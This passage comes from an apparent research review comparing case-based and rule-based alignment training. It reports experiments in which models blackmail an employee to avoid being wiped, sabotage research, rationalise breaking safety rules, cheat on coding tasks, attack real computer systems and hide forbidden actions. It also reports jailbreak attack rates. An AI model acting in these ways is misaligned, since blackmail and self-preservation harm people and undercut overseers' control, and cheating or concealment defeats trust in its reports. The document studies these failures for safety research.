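| Fine-tuning on case-based reasoning | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Preference training on case-based reasoning | 37.8% | 88.8% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 89.1% |

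CADA more than halved the attack rate, and the model answered slightly more of the safe requests than before. The attack rate also fell on two other collections of harmful requests, from 48.7% to 28.0% and from 34.0% to 18.0%. On Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, CADA lowered the attack rate only from 84.0% to 76.2%.

These results don't show that the model learned to give better reasons. The scoring formula allows a judge to grade the reasoning, but in the experiments a refusal scored 1 if it came with any reasoning and 0 if it didn't. Jin and colleagues chose this shortcut because the reasoning behind a correct refusal usually matched the type of harm. But a refusal with an irrelevant reason would also have scored 1, so the reward gave the model no incentive to choose better reasons.

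Every training request was also harmful. A model that refused everything and added a sentence of explanation would have scored perfectly. Only the drift penalty discouraged this, so it is encouraging that the model still answered safe requests. Many of those requests contain alarming words, which makes them much like near-miss cases. The gain was tiny, though, at about three of the test's 250 safe requests.

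The cases in CADA are also quite unlike decided cases, because they are illustrations in a prompt and no court or committee ruled on them. The model trains on its own reasoning, which the illustrations influenced, so it learns from the cases only indirectly.

The main results also don't compare reinforcement learning on cases with reinforcement learning on detailed rules, the comparison that matters most for choosing between the two. All the trained versions in the last table used cases. The fall from 30.5% to 20.4% shows the advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with rules might have produced a similar fall.

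Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that they could. Their models could consult a document of 107 safety rules whenever a request seemed to need it, but used no illustrative cases. Unlike CADA's, their training included harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A helpful and safe answer to one of these earned 1.5 points, and a refusal earned 0.5. After reinforcement learning, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 responded safely to 99.0% of harmful requests on average, up from 68.9%. Its needless refusals rose from 5.1% to 15.0% after the earlier fine-tuning stage, then fell to 4.3% after reinforcement learning.

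Detailed rules therefore need not make a model rigid if training also rewards it for helping. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Qwen3-Guard, the model that supplied the rewards, also graded the tests. The models and attacks also differed from those Jin and colleagues used, so nobody can tell from the two papers which method is better.

### Good actions with and without good reasons

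Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* instead studied how a model behaves when it works on its own and misconduct would help it. In one test, an AI with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's e-mail and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the AI. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

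Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such tests on average. Kutasov and colleagues think this was mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools and took no actions, and the lessons did not carry over to a new setting.

The researchers then trained copies of the model on different examples:

| Training examples | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
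| None | 22% |
| Good actions in dilemmas like the tests | 15% |
| Good actions in such dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The second and third rows come close to comparing outcome-only training with training with reasons. In both, the researchers kept only examples in which the model behaved well. To get better reasoning, they added an instruction while the model wrote its examples, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training. When they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set, the results were similar, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

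However, the two sets differed in more than their reasons. In one example written with the instruction, the model faces an unfair performance measure and plans to document the problem and object openly. In an example written without it, the model mostly summarises its situation and goals. Training on the first kind could teach a habit of raising concerns as well as the reason to raise them.

"Reasoning" here means the explanation the model shows the user, because the researchers had switched off its longer private reasoning. They did not test whether the explanations caused the better actions.

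### From giving advice to acting

In the advice examples, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the model what to do. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these examples worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, which had 85 million.

In Kyle's case, a model with this training considered five options. It rejected blackmail as a misuse of private information, noted that the company's leaders had approved the wipe, and decided to comply. Before the training, models that chose blackmail sometimes called it an ethical grey area.

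This is good evidence of transfer to a new setting. The training conversations and the tests both concern whether a good goal justifies breaking the rules, but they differ in who faces that problem and what the model can do. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or the larger test-like set.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the danger of training on dilemmas like the ones in the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

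### The role of the constitution

Anthropic's written principles shaped the advice examples at almost every stage. The researchers produced them in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve the message.
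5. Generate an answer, with an instruction to follow the constitution's values.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Leaving out the fourth step made little difference, with misconduct at 2%. Leaving out the sixth raised it to 19%, only three points below the rate with no training. Most of the benefit therefore came from the revised answers, while the dilemmas and first-draft answers taught the model very little about how to act.

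The experiment doesn't show that cases work without principles, because the constitution determined which dilemmas the model studied and what counted as a good answer, and nobody had decided the cases independently. The result is a better fit for Caputo's view that rules and examples depend on each other than for the hard-core casuists' view that a principle only summarises past verdicts.

The experiment also does not show that the constitution's text was essential in the last step. Kutasov and colleagues removed the rewrite altogether, but did not try one in which Claude improved its answer without the constitution. A careful second draft might have produced some of the same benefit.

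In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The stories included the characters' thoughts and reasons as well as their actions. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

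Some models could have memorised the constitution without adopting its values. In the study, models that remembered more of it also tended to behave better, which is evidence against pure memorisation. But models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

More varied training data also helped, as it had with Delphi. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the tests improved faster than with the original conversations.

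Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of situations, mostly on medium-sized and small Claude models, and they caution that other companies might get different results. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

### When later training rewards breaking the rules

Li and colleagues, whose Model Spec Midtraining trains models on documents about a specification before fine-tuning, also compared a specification containing only rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it.

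Khursheed and colleagues tested whether such training survives when later training rewards the opposite. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and wrote a constitution with five rules. The model should avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The last two rules made it easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution, because the original model had neither preference.

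The constitution came in three versions. One gave no reasons for its rules. Another required the model to follow them because they were in its constitution. The third based the other rules on American interests. Under that version, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

After training models on these constitutions, the researchers rewarded them for answering harmful requests that contained a particular trigger. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. The constitution-trained models reached 60% in the same number of steps, but by 120 steps the two rates were about equal. When the researchers also kept rewarding the constitution-trained models for following the constitution on other requests, their rate rose more slowly but still reached 65%.

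In 92% of the models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply, so the models had not simply forgotten the rules. The figure was 34% for the original model after the same training. One model called a shiv "just a small weapon", and another treated credit card fraud as acceptable because it was not lethal.

The models reasoned as if they were distinguishing a precedent, but the differences they pointed to were irrelevant, since the rule against serious harm contains no exception for small weapons. Pascal accused the Jesuits of much the same thing. The result shows how a model that has learned to reason about rules can use that skill to avoid them. Training that rewards a model for giving reasons, as CADA's does, needs to check whether the reasons are good.

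Models trained on the three versions of the constitution were about equally harmful and made similar excuses. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the reasons in the third version were poor guides to new cases. Concern for America's reputation doesn't explain what makes one request more harmful than another, whereas the reasons in the phone case concern consent and the privacy of two people. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each version, so they could have missed a modest difference.

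Some effects of the constitution training did survive in areas that the new rewards did not touch. When the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat on them, but on written tasks they cheated about half as often as the original model given the same rewards. Training the models to give harmful answers made the original model lie more on an honesty test, but hardly changed how much the constitution-trained models lied.

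Their results were less encouraging on tests like the one with Kyle. Before any harmful rewards, the two versions without American reasons took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. Teaching a model a constitution is therefore not enough to reproduce Anthropic's improvement. These five rules were much less detailed than Claude's constitution, and the training included no comparable set of carefully reasoned advice.

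Khursheed and colleagues also review work on whether such training lasts. Baines and others found that a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning could erase the effects of training on alignment documents. Schoen and others found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly after further training to make the model more capable. The results may differ because the later training rewarded the opposite behaviour in the first study and something unrelated in the second.

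### Side effects on other values

A developer who trains a model on examples of one value also needs to know what else will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then put each copy in situations where two values conflicted and measured how much its support for the other values had changed.

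If a model followed a value in a share *a* of the relevant situations before training and *a*′ afterwards, the score was (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) for an increase and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* for a decrease. For example, if training on one value raises the share for another from 60% to 80%, the score is 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to 100%.

The researchers tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05 between the predicted and actual rankings. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values in particular situations predicted the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest correlation this kind of measure could have reached was about 0.89.

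Liu and colleagues give a reason to study how a model applies a principle to cases before training the model on that principle, because two principles can read alike but affect the model very differently. Liu and colleagues mention earlier research in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who checked only whether the model had become more empathetic would have missed that second effect.

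Moral training can help a model resist pressure to misbehave while making its moral judgments less accurate. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested morally trained models in situations where they acted as agents and prompts pushed them to misbehave. At 27 billion parameters, this pressure worsened the score of a model without moral training by 0.162 on average, and that of a model trained on moral reasoning by only 0.031. Training that rewarded actions directly gave similar results, so at this size the reasoning had no clear extra benefit. Moral training also lowered accuracy on the ETHICS questions from 78.0% to 66.5%.

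### Evidence from newer models

Training aimed at known tests can produce improvements that extend beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on several publicly available safety tests at once while preserving its general abilities. The best methods also reduced the targeted problem on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

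These results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that training on test-like dilemmas improved little beyond test performance. Chen and colleagues used several tests for each problem, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. The problems were also already well understood, whereas a developer has no such tests for misconduct that nobody has noticed.

Public tests also become less informative with age. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the published blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage on four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. None took the harmful action in any of 48 attempts. The paper suggests that developers' training now covers these well-known scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

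Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every released model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Lindsey (2026) writes in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated.

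That argument resembles the excuse about the small weapon. The model had a rule against attacking real systems but came up with a reason the rule did not apply. Training on cases with good reasons could help with such mistakes if the cases included near misses, where evidence that a target is real changes the right decision. The advice examples taught Claude to weigh goals against rules, but a model must also describe its situation correctly to apply what it has learned.

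It may also become harder to tell whether a model uses the reasons it learned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If a model does more of its reasoning internally, a well-written explanation will be weaker evidence of how it decided, and researchers will have to rely more on its internal activity and on tests that change the facts of a case.

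### Training on decisions by real people

None of these experiments used the decisions of a court or an ethics board to train an assistant's conduct. The system that learned Chinese sentencing from explanations used real judgments, but its task was to predict a court's verdict. The engineering board's opinions, which give facts, conclusions and reasons, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one model on the facts and conclusions and another on the full opinions, then compare how they act when they find a safety fault that an employer wants to hide.

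*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) comes closer to training on real decisions, although its data came from ordinary people choosing between hypothetical patients. Fine-tuning on 3,960 of these choices made language models substantially better at predicting the same group's choices. Before fine-tuning, the models favoured lighter drinkers much less often than people did, and they never expressed indecision. Afterwards, they expressed indecision in a substantial share of their answers.

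Learning when to be undecided is useful, since a forced choice can hide doubt. But the models learned from choices without reasons. A person might prefer the patient who drinks less because the transplant is more likely to succeed, or because they think the other patient is less deserving. These reasons lead to different choices when a heavy drinker has the better medical prospects.
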